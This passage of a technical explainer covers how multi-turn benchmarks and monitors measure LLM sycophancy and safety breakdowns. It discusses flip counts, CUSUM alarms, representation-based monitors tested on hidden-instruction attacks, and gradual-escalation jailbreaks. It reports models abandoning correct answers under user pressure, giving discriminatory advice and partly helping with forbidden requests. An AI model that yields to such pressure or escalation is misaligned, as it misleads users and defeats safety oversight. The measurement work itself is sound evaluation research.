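Number of Flips measures consistency, so a model that is wrong from start to finish gets the same perfect count as one that is never wrong. The alternating model gets the worst count, even though it ends with the right position and gives more acceptable replies than the model that changes position once and never changes back.

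Reporting the number of turns held alongside the flip count reveals the first pattern. But a model that misses at turn 1 and then holds for the other four also scores 0 turns held. The share of acceptable replies would show the difference.

### What SYCON Bench found

Hong and colleagues tested 17 models on 500 opening questions, each with four scripted follow-ups. In 100 of these, the model has to defend one side of a debate. Another 200 contain a stereotype and 200 contain a false assumption, which the model should challenge and keep challenging as the user argues for it. GPT-4o judges every reply.

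To validate the judge, the researchers compared its labels with human labels on 100 DeepSeek-v3 samples per scenario. Cohen's kappa was 0.92 for debates, 0.69 for stereotypes and 0.63 for false assumptions. Debate positions are explicit, while a reply to a loaded question may correct the premise so gently that people disagree about whether it did. The benchmark reports Number of Flips only for debates because the model has no assigned side to defend in the other scenarios.

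These are some of the results for models from 2024 and early 2025:

| Model | Debate: turns held | Debate: number of flips | Stereotypes: turns held | False assumptions: turns held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.83 | 2.63 | 0.72 | 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 4.90 | 0.02 | 1.32 | 2.35 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 0.08 | 1.23 | 2.92 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 | 0.25 | 2.73 | 2.92 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 4.85 | 0.08 | 2.72 | 3.21 |
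| o3-mini | 4.97 | 0.01 | 2.31 | 2.98 |

Together, the two debate metrics can show when a model changed sides and whether it changed back. Over 100 debates, o3-mini's 4.97 means that it lost three turns in total, and its 0.01 means that it changed sides once. The only pattern that fits both scores is that it held its position for two turns in a single debate, changed sides at turn 3 and never changed back.

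The small Qwen model, by contrast, typically left its assigned side by the second turn but also returned to it, so it is better described as unstable than as defeated. It changed sides an average of 2.63 times per debate. Changes between two labels must alternate in direction, so this implies an average of at least 0.8 returns to the assigned side per debate.

Different behavior can also produce the same averages. The large Qwen model lost ten turns and changed sides twice. It may have started two debates on the wrong side and then corrected itself, or it may have been wrong throughout one debate and given in late in two others.

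GPT-4o held its position for 4.67 turns in debates but only 1.23 on stereotypes. A model that overlooks the stereotype in its first reply scores 0 without ever having held the position, so the lower score doesn't show that GPT-4o gave up a position quickly. Hong and colleagues examined the equivalent problem for false assumptions by asking models that had missed one in their first reply directly whether it was true. The models correctly called it false 51% to 75% of the time, depending on the model. Many first-turn failures were therefore due to neither ignorance nor a change of position.

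### More turns and a user who adapts

SYCON Bench stops after five turns, and its user follows a script. SPINE, the benchmark by Tang and colleagues, draws on the same two sources of stereotypes and false assumptions, but its simulated user adapts to the model's replies for up to 25 turns. Its mean break turn counts each censored conversation as 25. It tested four commercial models from 2026 on 100 questions of each kind:

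| Model | False assumptions: broken by turn 5, by turn 25 | Mean break turn | Stereotypes: broken by turn 5, by turn 25 | Mean break turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51%, 97% | 6.0 | 41%, 62% | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50%, 92% | 7.8 | 30%, 55% | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42%, 74% | 11.0 | 9%, 21% | 21.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25%, 65% | 14.7 | 0%, 20% | 22.6 |

GPT-5.6 Terra would have had a perfect score on stereotypes in a five-turn test, but it gave way on a fifth of them by turn 25. Few of these failures occurred because a model lacked the correct position from the start. Each model began between two and eight of its 100 conversations about false assumptions without the correct position, and none of its conversations about stereotypes. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, so its own results may be biased.

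These numbers don't show that newer models are worse than the ones in SYCON Bench, because the tests are so different. Tang and colleagues measured part of that difference by running SYCON Bench's scripts on DeepSeek V4 Pro. By turn 5, the model had broken on 20% of false assumptions with the scripts, 33% with an adaptive user limited to SYCON Bench's four strategies, and 50% with an adaptive user who had more arguments to choose from. Both adapting to the model's replies and having more arguments seem to matter, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without a description of the user.

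A flip also does not show that a model has lost the correct answer, because a flip metric records only what the model tells the user. Some models expose the reasoning they write before replying. Where Tang and colleagues could check this reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of breaks, depending on the model and question type.

### When changing position is the right response

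The user in SPINE is wrong by design, and the user in SYCON Bench's debates never offers an argument. Real users are sometimes right, and *FIGS* objects that a flip count then penalizes a model for justifiably changing its mind.

*FIGS* uses two rules to separate justified changes of position from unjustified ones. Suppose a team lead says that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, and the model replies that the missed deadline doesn't prove intent. Under the first rule, the model should hold its position if the user simply insists or mentions their seniority. Under the second, it should revise its position if the user produces a verified message in which the colleague admits to sabotaging the project. A flip count would mark that revision as a failure and a refusal to revise as a success.

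The *FIGS* judge reads the whole conversation instead of labeling replies one at a time, because these rules depend on why the model changed its position. It gives a score from 1 (a pass) to 4 (a severe failure) and then lists the broken rules. Any score of 2 or more counts as a failure.

The researchers tested their objection on 55 scenarios in which the user introduces valid evidence partway through, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the assistant. They applied SYCON Bench's debate judge to Luna's replies, using its first answer as the assigned side, and compared the resulting flips with their own judge's verdicts.

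| | *FIGS* judge: pass | *FIGS* judge: fail |
|---|---|---|
| No flip (30 conversations) | 21 | 9 |
| At least one flip (25 conversations) | 14 | 11 |

Fourteen of the 25 flips were appropriate updates. The other 11 occurred in conversations that failed, but for reasons *FIGS* describes as unrelated to the flip. In nine more failed conversations, the model accommodated the user steadily without changing sides, so the flip count missed them. The failure rate was 44% with a flip and 30% without one, so a flip was a poor guide to failure in these conversations.

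This supports the objection, but the test conditions favor the objection. SYCON Bench assigns the model a side, and the user in its debates gives no reasons, so a flip there is much more likely to be a real failure. *FIGS* acknowledges that the SYCON Bench judge was not built for its scenarios, and it doesn't claim that SYCON Bench ranks models wrongly. *FIGS* also relies on its own judge for the verdict that 14 updates were appropriate.

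The second rule has been tested less than the first. The benchmark shows that its judge can excuse a justified change, but in the main evaluation, which ran eight models under two system prompts, the judge never found that a model had refused to accept valid evidence. Current models may update readily, or the evidence in these scenarios may be too hard to refuse. In most of the 21 conversations that passed without a flip, Luna's first answer was already correct, so there was nothing to update.

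With an ordinary system prompt, models failed between 26.2% (Grok 4.6) and 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the 390 sycophancy scenarios. GPT-6-Astra failed 27.4%. On average, models yielded to pressure in 33% of scenarios, weighed evidence unfairly in 18%, and gave disproportionate praise or blame in 16%. A model can fail in either of the last two ways without changing its position.

### Counting only changes from correct to incorrect

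When the task has an answer key, a simpler fix is to ignore flips from a wrong answer to a right one. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six older models whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, then told them they were wrong. His capitulation rate counts every reversal, and his sycophantic capitulation rate counts only reversals from correct to incorrect.

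On average, the models reversed 25.4% of their answers. Harmful reversals made up 19.4% of all trials and corrections about 6%. The distinction matters because the user always disagreed with the model and there were only two possible answers. Whenever the model was wrong, the user was right, so switching corrected the answer.

Both rates are shares of all trials, so a model that starts with more correct answers has more opportunities for harmful reversals. The models began about 60% correct, so harmful reversals affected roughly a third of the initially correct answers, and corrections affected about 15% of the initially wrong ones. With two possible answers, accuracy should fall by the harmful share minus the corrected share, or about 13 points, but Jittham reports a fall of 6.3. He measured initial accuracy in a separate run, which might explain some of the gap.

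Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, uses a separate denominator for each kind of change. The cave rate, k, is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong. The correction rate, c, is the share of initially wrong answers that become correct. If a is the initial accuracy, then

change in accuracy = (1 - a) × c - a × k

and a challenge improves accuracy when a is below c / (c + k).

Leaving corrections out of the flip count can reverse the conclusion. Lee challenged Qwen3-4B's answers to about 1,000 multiple-choice questions and varied how much the model could write before answering again.

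| Limit on the reply | Cave rate | Correction rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | -1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

Longer replies turned a small loss (within the margin of error) into a clear gain, even though they made the model look worse by cave rate alone. Lee tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters and one wording of the challenge, so the gain may not carry over to other models. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two even smaller models flipped on 42% and 43% of their correct answers but corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. By Lee's formula, the challenges would help those models only if less than about a quarter of their initial answers were correct.

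*Geometric Parrots* (2026) warns against comparing capitulation and correction rates directly, because capitulation rates cover initially correct answers and correction rates cover initially wrong ones. It also subtracts a control rate, because models sometimes change their answers when asked again without new information. After that subtraction, seeing a peer's response had no detectable effect on capitulation in five of ten models, though it increased corrections in all ten.

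In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed each conversation with only the user's objection removed, as a control. On some arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer up to 26% of the time without any objection. An uncorrected flip rate would include these changes as if the user's objection had caused them.

Their experiment also shows that a single flip rate would count a model correcting its mistakes the same as a model giving up correct answers under pressure. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped wrong answers more often than correct ones, by 51 percentage points. Under most of the polite objections, it redid the calculation in 70% to 91% of replies, compared with 15% in the control. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped correct answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and showed no work in most of its flips.

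Counting only harmful changes therefore answers part of the objection in *FIGS*, because a model no longer loses points for correcting itself. But this method doesn't work in a debate with no answer key, and it can't detect accommodation that leaves the answer unchanged. In another comparison, *FIGS* replayed 400 exchanges from SycEval, an earlier benchmark that checks for changes in correctness. Its judge found 37 cases, all mild, in which the model accommodated the user without a change in correctness, for instance by giving unearned praise or accepting a false premise.

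A model can make a serious concession to the user without its reply counting as a flip. In one SPINE conversation, the user claimed that people of a certain nationality were generally thieves. The model told the user not to believe that about everyone in the country, but to act as though it were true. The judge scored the reply 1 out of 4 for how firmly it held the correct position. The reply didn't count as a flip because only a 0 does, although a separate check flagged it as discriminatory advice.

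## How is a break found in a falling score?

A concession too small to count as a flip can still lower a score, as in the SPINE conversation about thieves. To find a break in a series of scores, researchers must decide how large a fall matters and what to measure it from.

### Four rules

Write s_t for the score of the reply at turn t, with higher scores better. The three comparisons introduced earlier then become three simple rules:

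- Fixed line: s_t ≤ L
- Fall from the opening turn: s_1 - s_t ≥ d
- Fall from the previous turn: s_(t-1) - s_t ≥ d

Here L is the line and d is the smallest fall that counts. The break turn is the first turn that meets the condition.

A cumulative change-point test instead adds up small shortfalls over several turns. The best-known version is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It compares each score with a target μ and subtracts an allowance k, so that ordinary variation doesn't add up to an alarm:

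C_t = max(0, C_(t-1) + μ - s_t - k), starting from C_0 = 0

The alarm goes off when C_t reaches a chosen level h. C_t can't fall below zero, so a long run of good replies can't offset a later decline.

Here is the calculation for the eight scores used earlier, with a target of 5, an allowance of 0.5 and an alarm level of 3:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
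| Score | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Shortfall minus allowance | -0.5 | -0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| CUSUM total | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 8.5 | 9 |

The alarm comes at turn 6. The total was last at zero after turn 2, which suggests that the decline began at turn 3. CUSUM therefore gives two turn numbers, the alarm and the probable start of the change, and a study needs to specify which one it calls the break turn.

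The rules' results differ more clearly on other conversations. In this table, the fixed line is 3, a fall must be at least two points to count, and the CUSUM settings are unchanged.

| Conversation | Scores | Fixed line | Fall from opening | Fall from previous | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier example | 5 5 4 3 4 2 1 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Slow slide | 5 5 4 4 3 3 2 2 | 5 | 5 | none | 6 |
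| Single dip | 5 5 5 2 5 5 5 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | none |
| Poor throughout | 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 | 1 | none | none | 2 |
| Slightly low | 5 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 | none | none | none | 7 |

A fixed threshold is the easiest rule to explain, and it also flags a model that scores badly from the start. *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) applies one to 4,053 adversarial dialogues of three to ten turns. A judge scores every reply from 1 to 10, the lowest score becomes the dialogue's score, and anything below 7 counts as a successful attack.

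A line has the drawback of treating all scores on the same side of it alike. Tang and colleagues therefore supplement theirs with the area under the strength curve. They add up the scores over all 25 turns, counting every turn from the collapse onward as 0, and divide by the maximum of 100. A model that scores 4 throughout gets 1, and one that scores 1 throughout gets 0.25, although neither collapses. But a model that defends the correct position perfectly for six turns and collapses at turn 7 gets 0.24, almost the same as the model that scored 1 throughout. The area combines strength with duration, so it can't replace the break turn.

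### When a good start counts against a model

In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) measure how far scores fall from the first turn in real medical conversations. They collected questions and follow-ups that patients had posted on a Reddit forum and asked five models to answer them in order. GPT-4o compared each answer with a verified physician's and scored it 0, 50 or 100. A conversation counts as degraded if its later scores average more than 10 points below the first.

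| Model | Average first score | Average third score | Degraded conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 57.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 47.3 | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 50.2 | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 42.6 | 39.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.1 | 38.7% |

GPT-5 degraded far more often than Llama, but its average third answer was still better than Llama's average first answer. The difference in degradation is partly due to the scoring rule, because conversations with higher first scores degrade more easily. A conversation that starts at 0 can never degrade. In the 129 of 238 conversations that have three questions, one that starts at 50 degrades only if at least one later answer is completely wrong, while one that starts at 100 degrades if a single later answer is only partly correct. The rule measures whether a model got worse, so it isn't a good basis for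 deciding which model to consult.

Comparing each score with the previous one misses a slow decline. It is also more sensitive to random error, because the difference between two scores contains the errors of both.

### False alarms and delay

CUSUM can detect a decline even when every reply passes. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) argues for this kind of test, describing conversations that become unsafe as a whole even though a filter approves every message.

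*SafeDream* (2026), a monitor for such conversations, estimates a risk between 0 and 1 at each turn. It converts the risk to log-odds, the logarithm of the risk divided by one minus the risk, and feeds that into CUSUM. If harmless turns have a risk of 0.1 and an attack stays at 0.3, each turn of the attack adds about 1.35 to the total. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would never flag this attack, but a CUSUM with an alarm level of 4 would flag it on its third turn.

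Settings that raise the alarm sooner also tend to cause more false alarms. Lowering the alarm level from 3 to 2 raises the alarm at turn 4 instead of turn 6 in the eight-score example, but it also triggers an alarm for the single dip, whose total reaches 2.5. Raising the allowance from 0.5 to 1 prevents an alarm in the slightly low conversation, but the alarm for the slow slide then comes at turn 7 instead of turn 6.

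Whether a single dip should trigger an alarm depends on what happened at that turn. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) examined how well GPT models recognized a crisis during emotional conversations. In one conversation, a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm. GPT-4o averaged 6.76 on crisis detection, but scored as low as 3.6 in the early turns when the disclosure came. By turns 8 to 10, its scores routinely returned to between 9 and 10. A test tuned to ignore temporary dips could miss the most dangerous part of that conversation.

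A small but lasting shortfall raises the opposite problem. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far a model's output probabilities moved from those of a reference model that saw the same conversation, and found that the gap leveled off. A CUSUM total would keep rising even after the score stopped getting worse. If the score settles one point below the target and the allowance is 0.5, the total rises by half a point every turn until the alarm goes off.

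Engineers often choose the allowance and alarm level by the average run length, the expected number of observations before an alarm. SAS, which makes statistical software, advises in its documentation that the average run length should be long when nothing has changed and short after a shift. That makes sense for a factory line that runs for months, but for conversations, the share of unchanged conversations with any alarm is easier to interpret. For example, a constant 1% chance of a false alarm at each turn gives an average run length of 100 turns, but 22% of unchanged 25-turn conversations would trigger an alarm.

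*SafeDream* cites a proof that CUSUM has the shortest possible detection delay for a given false-alarm rate. The proof applies when the scores are independent and their distributions before and after the change are known. Scores from a conversation aren't independent, since each reply depends on what came before. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends testing for a change in how the next score depends on the history, though this dependence is harder to estimate.

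*SafeDream* also subtracts the average log-odds of harmless conversations, with no further allowance. The additions in a harmless conversation then average zero, but because the total can't go below zero, random variation still pushes it up, roughly with the square root of the number of turns. An alarm level that works well for ten turns could therefore produce many false alarms over a hundred.

### Too little data for a baseline

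The target of 5 in the example came from the judge's scale, on which 5 means fully safe. Many scores have no such target, so researchers must estimate a normal score from other conversations or from the start of the same one. Other conversations supply more data but may be easier or harder than the one being measured. The start of the same conversation supplies very little data. If scores normally vary with a standard deviation of one point, the average score of the first three replies has a standard error of 0.58, which is more than the allowance in the example.

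The score may also already be falling in the opening turns. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave three models 100-turn tasks with an exact answer at every turn, such as tracking a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even in conversations whose questions never became harder. Those conversations were meant to be the detectors' baseline for normal behavior, but most versions of the accuracy detector had no setting that kept false alarms at or below 5%.

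To separate this early collapse from later changes, Şenol replaced the conversation history with a correct summary of the current state. Accuracy then stayed high, and the detectors had to find only the points where he had made the questions harder. One version of CUSUM, which used the first 30 turns as its baseline, caught the change in 14 of 18 conversations with Llama-3 70B, but also raised alarms in 3 of 12 conversations where the difficulty stayed the same. SPINE's conversations have at most 25 turns, so they would end before that baseline was complete.

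Şenol also derives the smallest fall in accuracy that a single check can reliably detect. Write p₀ for accuracy before the fall, p₁ for accuracy after it, and n for the number of answers in the window. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection,

p₀ - p₁ ≥ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 - p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 - p₁))) / √n

If accuracy starts at 80%, the smallest fall that a window of 20 answers can reveal is about 24 percentage points, according to the formula. With eight answers, it is about 38 points, and all eight must come after the change. Repeated checks need a stricter threshold to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. With 67 checks, the smallest detectable fall for a 20-answer window also rises to 38 points. In simulations, the detectors could find a break within a single 100-turn conversation only when accuracy fell by about 50 points.

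Pooling conversations makes much smaller falls detectable. In the simulations, the smallest detectable fall was 20 points with six conversations per turn and 10 points with 18. However, the simulated falls all occurred at the same turn. Real conversations break at different turns, so pooling them spreads the change over several turns.

### Sudden breaks can average into a slow decline

Suppose five conversations each go from a perfect 5 to a 1 in a single turn:

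| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conversation 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conversation 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conversation 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Conversation 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 5 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1 |

The average falls in a straight line, although no conversation scored 2, 3 or 4. A reader who saw only the bottom row might conclude that the model weakens a little with every message.

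Psychologists have long known from studies of learning that averaging can hide abrupt changes in individual scores. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, simulated 50 learners who each jumped from guessing to near-perfect accuracy at different times. Their average was a smooth learning curve that described none of them. Real data can have the same problem. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, found that several curve segments fitted 25,280 individual records better than one smooth curve did, even after accounting for the extra complexity.

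Researchers can make sudden changes visible by lining up conversations at the turn where each one changed, instead of at the start. In the example, this would show five drops from 5 to 1. But choosing that turn by a threshold can create a jump where there is none. Suppose a model never changes, and every reply has a three-in-four chance of scoring 4 and a one-in-four chance of scoring 2, for a true average of 3.5. If we line up the conversations at their first 2, every earlier score is a 4, so the model appears to suddenly lose two points. The average returns to 3.5 after that turn, which shows that the drop is an artifact.

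Smith and Ell checked how large this effect was in their own field. People learning a sorting rule went from about 55% correct to 96%, and simulations indicated that almost all of that jump was real, because people scoring around 55% seldom reached the 83% cutoff by luck. A model whose scores already hover near the threshold can cross it by luck much more easily.

### A threshold can make a slow decline look sudden

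Suppose the score in every conversation falls by 0.4 points per turn, and individual scores vary around this trend with a standard deviation of 0.5. A reply is unsafe if it scores below 3.5.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Unsafe replies | 0% | 1% | 8% | 27% | 58% | 84% | 96% | 100% |

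The unsafe share barely changes for three turns and then jumps from 8% to 84% over the next three, even though the score falls at the same rate throughout. Setting the line at a different score would move the jump to another turn.

The spread of scores at each turn helps show whether breaks are sudden, which neither an average score nor a failure rate can settle. If conversations break suddenly, most scores will be either high or low, with few in between, and the low group will grow. If they decline gradually and together, the scores will form one group that moves down. The judge needs a fine enough scale to show this difference, since a judge that can give only 0, 50 or 100 will make any decline look like a series of steps.

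### Evidence on sudden and gradual breaks

Cao and colleagues report that safety scores fluctuated during the first three turns of a dialogue and fell markedly after turn 4. This result comes from average curves for a single type of dialogue, built around fallacious arguments, so it doesn't necessarily show a model resisting at first and then giving way.

The test design may also explain the fall. Human annotators wrote the user's messages in advance while talking to GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM, and the benchmark gives every tested model the resulting history. A tested model's reply at turn 4 therefore has no effect on what it sees at turn 5. The annotators were trying to get an unsafe reply, so the fall may reflect where they tended to place their hardest messages. The later averages also include only the longer dialogues. The result is reasonable evidence that the later messages were harder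 to handle safely, but weak evidence that models break suddenly.

Munnangi and Savage identify three patterns in their medical conversations. Claude Haiku starts high and falls steeply, GPT-4o and Gemini fall and then level off, and Llama declines at every turn. The averages don't separate these patterns well. All five models lost more between the first and second answers than between the second and third. Claude Haiku lost 20.4 points and then 4.6, while GPT-4o lost 6.4 and then 1.6, so the falls differ mainly in size rather than shape. Llama's average rose slightly, from 40.1 at turn 3 to 41.0 across turns 4 to 6, so it can't have declined at every turn.

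Much of the fall may come from harder questions rather than a change in the models. Munnangi and Savage repeated the test, replacing the models' earlier answers in the history with the physicians' answers. If earlier mistakes had caused the decline, scores should have risen. Instead, GPT-5's average at turn 3 fell from 59.0 to 50.0, and GPT-4o and Llama also did worse. Only Claude Haiku improved significantly, by 3.6 points at that turn. The researchers conclude that the follow-up questions are harder. That is probably the main reason, but the swap also replaced long answers in each model's own style with much shorter ones, which may itself have lowered scores.

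The order of scores within each conversation is better evidence of whether the breaks last. After a completely wrong answer, the next one was also completely wrong 35% to 44% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 6% to 22% after a fully correct answer. Completely wrong answers cluster, but more than half were followed by an answer that was at least partly correct. This looks more like a series of dips than a permanent drop. The clustering doesn't prove that one mistake leads to another, since a difficult case can produce several mistakes independently.

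*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports that models' internal representations drift steadily away from those associated with refusal, and that some contexts also produce abrupt shifts. These findings are compatible. If a model refuses only while some internal quantity stays above a certain level, a steady decline in that quantity will produce a sudden change in its replies.

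### Does the score follow the behavior?

All four rules assume that the score falls when the behavior gets worse. Şenol tested this with three scores that don't require the correct answer, so a company could calculate them while a model is in use. Consistency measures how often repeated attempts give the same answer. Coherence measures whether neighboring steps of the reasoning avoid contradicting each other. Stability measures how similar the repeated attempts are in wording and meaning. These were the results for GPT-4o-mini with the full conversation history:

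| Measure | Turns 1-5 | Turns 81-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

A detector based on falling stability would not have raised an alarm while the model went from mostly right to almost always wrong. Consistency rose during turns 6 to 15, while accuracy halved, and fell only later. Şenol's explanation is that a model can lose track of the correct state and then reason smoothly and repeatedly from the wrong one.

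The experiment is enough to rule out using these three scores as stand-ins for correctness without first checking them against real answers. It used older models and tasks with exact answers, and only GPT-4o-mini had complete data for consistency and stability. It doesn't show that a judge's safety scores fail in the same way.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) had a model score each exchange on its own, and the average of these scores closely matched the score for the whole conversation. This match isn't enough to show that the scores locate a break correctly, because the average can match even if the worst score falls on the wrong turn.

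### Looking inside the model

A monitor can also measure the model's internal state instead of its replies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, recorded the list of numbers computed at one of a model's layers after each new piece of context. They found a direction in which these numbers tend to move when the model is heading toward unsafe behavior. A monitor can score either the current state or the transition, which is the change since the previous step.

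Transitions worked better than states, with an average AUROC of 0.925 across six models compared with 0.884. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random scoring would get 0.5. The advantage ranged from zero for Qwen3-14B to 0.082 for Mistral-Small-24B. Transitions probably work better because subtracting the previous state removes what the two states share, such as the effect of a long context.

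The comparison comes from AgentDojo, a test in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI agent retrieves with its tools. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how well the monitor finds the break turn in a conversation with a user. The monitor also reacted mainly to the presence of an inserted instruction, whether or not it was harmful. In a controlled test on one model, the monitor flagged 98% of harmless instructions and 100% of malicious ones.

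For conversations that unfold over several turns, the researchers add up the transitions. All the intermediate states cancel, so the sum is just the difference between the current state and the opening one:

(h₁ - h₀) + (h₂ - h₁) + ... + (h_t - h_(t-1)) = h_t - h₀

Adding up the score's changes from one turn to the next gives its total change since the opening turn. This sum isn't a CUSUM, because it can fall below zero and includes no allowance for normal movement.

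That omission matters in long conversations. In ASEval, another agent test, only about a quarter of the steps contained harmful instructions. Small movements during the harmless steps added up and obscured the harmful ones, so the monitor caught only 7% to 40% of attacks, depending on the model. The researchers then adjusted the direction so that harmless steps averaged roughly zero and their most common variations no longer affected the score. After that, the monitor caught 60% to 85% of attacks with no false alarms.

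An alarm in an attacked conversation can still come too early. Before the adjustment, the monitor for Qwen3-32B flagged four of the attacked conversations, and all four alarms came before the first harmful instruction. A detection rate would count these as successes, but they were false alarms in conversations that happened to turn harmful later. With the adjustment, 84% to 87% of alarms came at or after the first harmful instruction in the two models the researchers checked.

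The method also worked on ordinary conversations without tools, though less evenly. For five of the six models, the unadjusted monitor caught at least 92% of successful attacks, but for Qwen3-30B-A3B it caught only 14%. The method was weaker still when an agent made an unsafe choice on its own, with no inserted instruction and no harmful goal spread across several turns, and its AUROC in those cases reached only 0.65 to 0.71 for the more capable models.

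## How much does the result depend on where the threshold is set?

An AUROC summarizes a monitor's performance across all thresholds, but identifying a break turn requires choosing one. That choice changes how many conversations count as broken and at which turn.

Researchers use "strict" and "loose" in opposite ways. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a Bengali safety benchmark, calls its success rate strict when only fully harmful replies count. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a study of safety classifiers, describes a classifier whose strict mode also counts merely controversial content as unsafe. It is clearer to call a threshold "broad" if mild failures count and "narrow" if only severe ones do.

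Broadening a threshold can never delay a break, because every reply that failed before still fails and an earlier reply may now fail too. The any-turn unsafe rate therefore rises or stays the same, and the survival curve falls or stays the same. But the average break turn among broken conversations can rise or fall. Suppose that in two of ten conversations a model gives partial help at turn 2 and full help at turn 3, while in five others it gives only partial help, at turn 8. If only full help counts, the average is turn 3. If partial help counts too, it is (2 × 2 + 5 × 8) / 7 = 6.3. The model then appears to last about twice as long, although no conversation broke later than before.

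### Partial help and full help

Suppose model A gives partial help with a forbidden request at turn 2 but never gives full help. Model B refuses until turn 6 and then helps fully.

| What counts as a failure | Model A breaks at | Model B breaks at |
|---|---|---|
| Partial or full help | turn 2 | turn 6 |
| Full help only | never | turn 6 |

A breaks first under the broad threshold, but only B breaks under the narrow one. Which model is safer depends on what A revealed. If it was general background, B is clearly worse. But A may be just as dangerous if it revealed a different piece at each turn and the pieces add up to the full answer.

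Wang and colleagues report results from their *MUSE* platform at both thresholds. Full compliance means the reply gives the user the harmful capability, even if it also contains disclaimers. Partial compliance means the reply gives incomplete but usable help. The table covers two of their procedures, both run with text only. One escalates gradually from harmless messages, and the other applies heavy pressure from the first turn. Each percentage is a share of about 200 runs.

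| Model | Gradual: full | Gradual: full or partial | Gap | Pressure: full | Pressure: full or partial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 49% | 37 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 73% | 46 | 27% | 42% | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 84% | 34 | 31% | 45% | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% | 83% | 56 | 9% | 22% | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 20% | 67% | 47 | 72% | 80% | 8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 34% | 79% | 45 | 25% | 28% | 3 |

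Under gradual escalation, the choice of threshold changes the failure rate by 34 to 56 percentage points. Under immediate pressure, it changes the rate by 3 to 15 points for five models and not at all for Claude. (Some gaps differ by a point from the rounded percentages.) The choice can also change which model looks safer. Under gradual escalation, Gemini 3 Flash has the third-lowest failure rate when only full compliance counts, but the fifth-lowest when partial compliance counts too.

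The gap is the share of runs in which the model helped partly but never fully. It is also the distance between two survival curves. Write S_full(t) for the share of runs without full compliance by turn t, and S_any(t) for the share without compliance of either kind. Then

gap(t) = S_full(t) - S_any(t)

A run counts toward the gap from its first partly compliant reply, and stops counting if the model later complies fully. The gap therefore depends on the model, the horizon and how the user's messages develop. In *MUSE*, it averaged only 1.3 points when the user made a single direct request.

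The result also depends on the user's messages. Averaged over the six models, the two multi-turn procedures produced almost the same share of full compliance, 28.5% with gradual escalation and 27.5% with immediate pressure. But in another 44.1% of the gradual runs, the model complied partially but never fully, compared with 8.7% of the pressure runs. This is probably because gradual escalation includes many intermediate questions, and a model can answer some of them without answering the last. When the user demands everything at once, the model more often either complies or refuses. In 22% of the pressure runs, the model only refused outright, which happened in almost none of the gradual runs.

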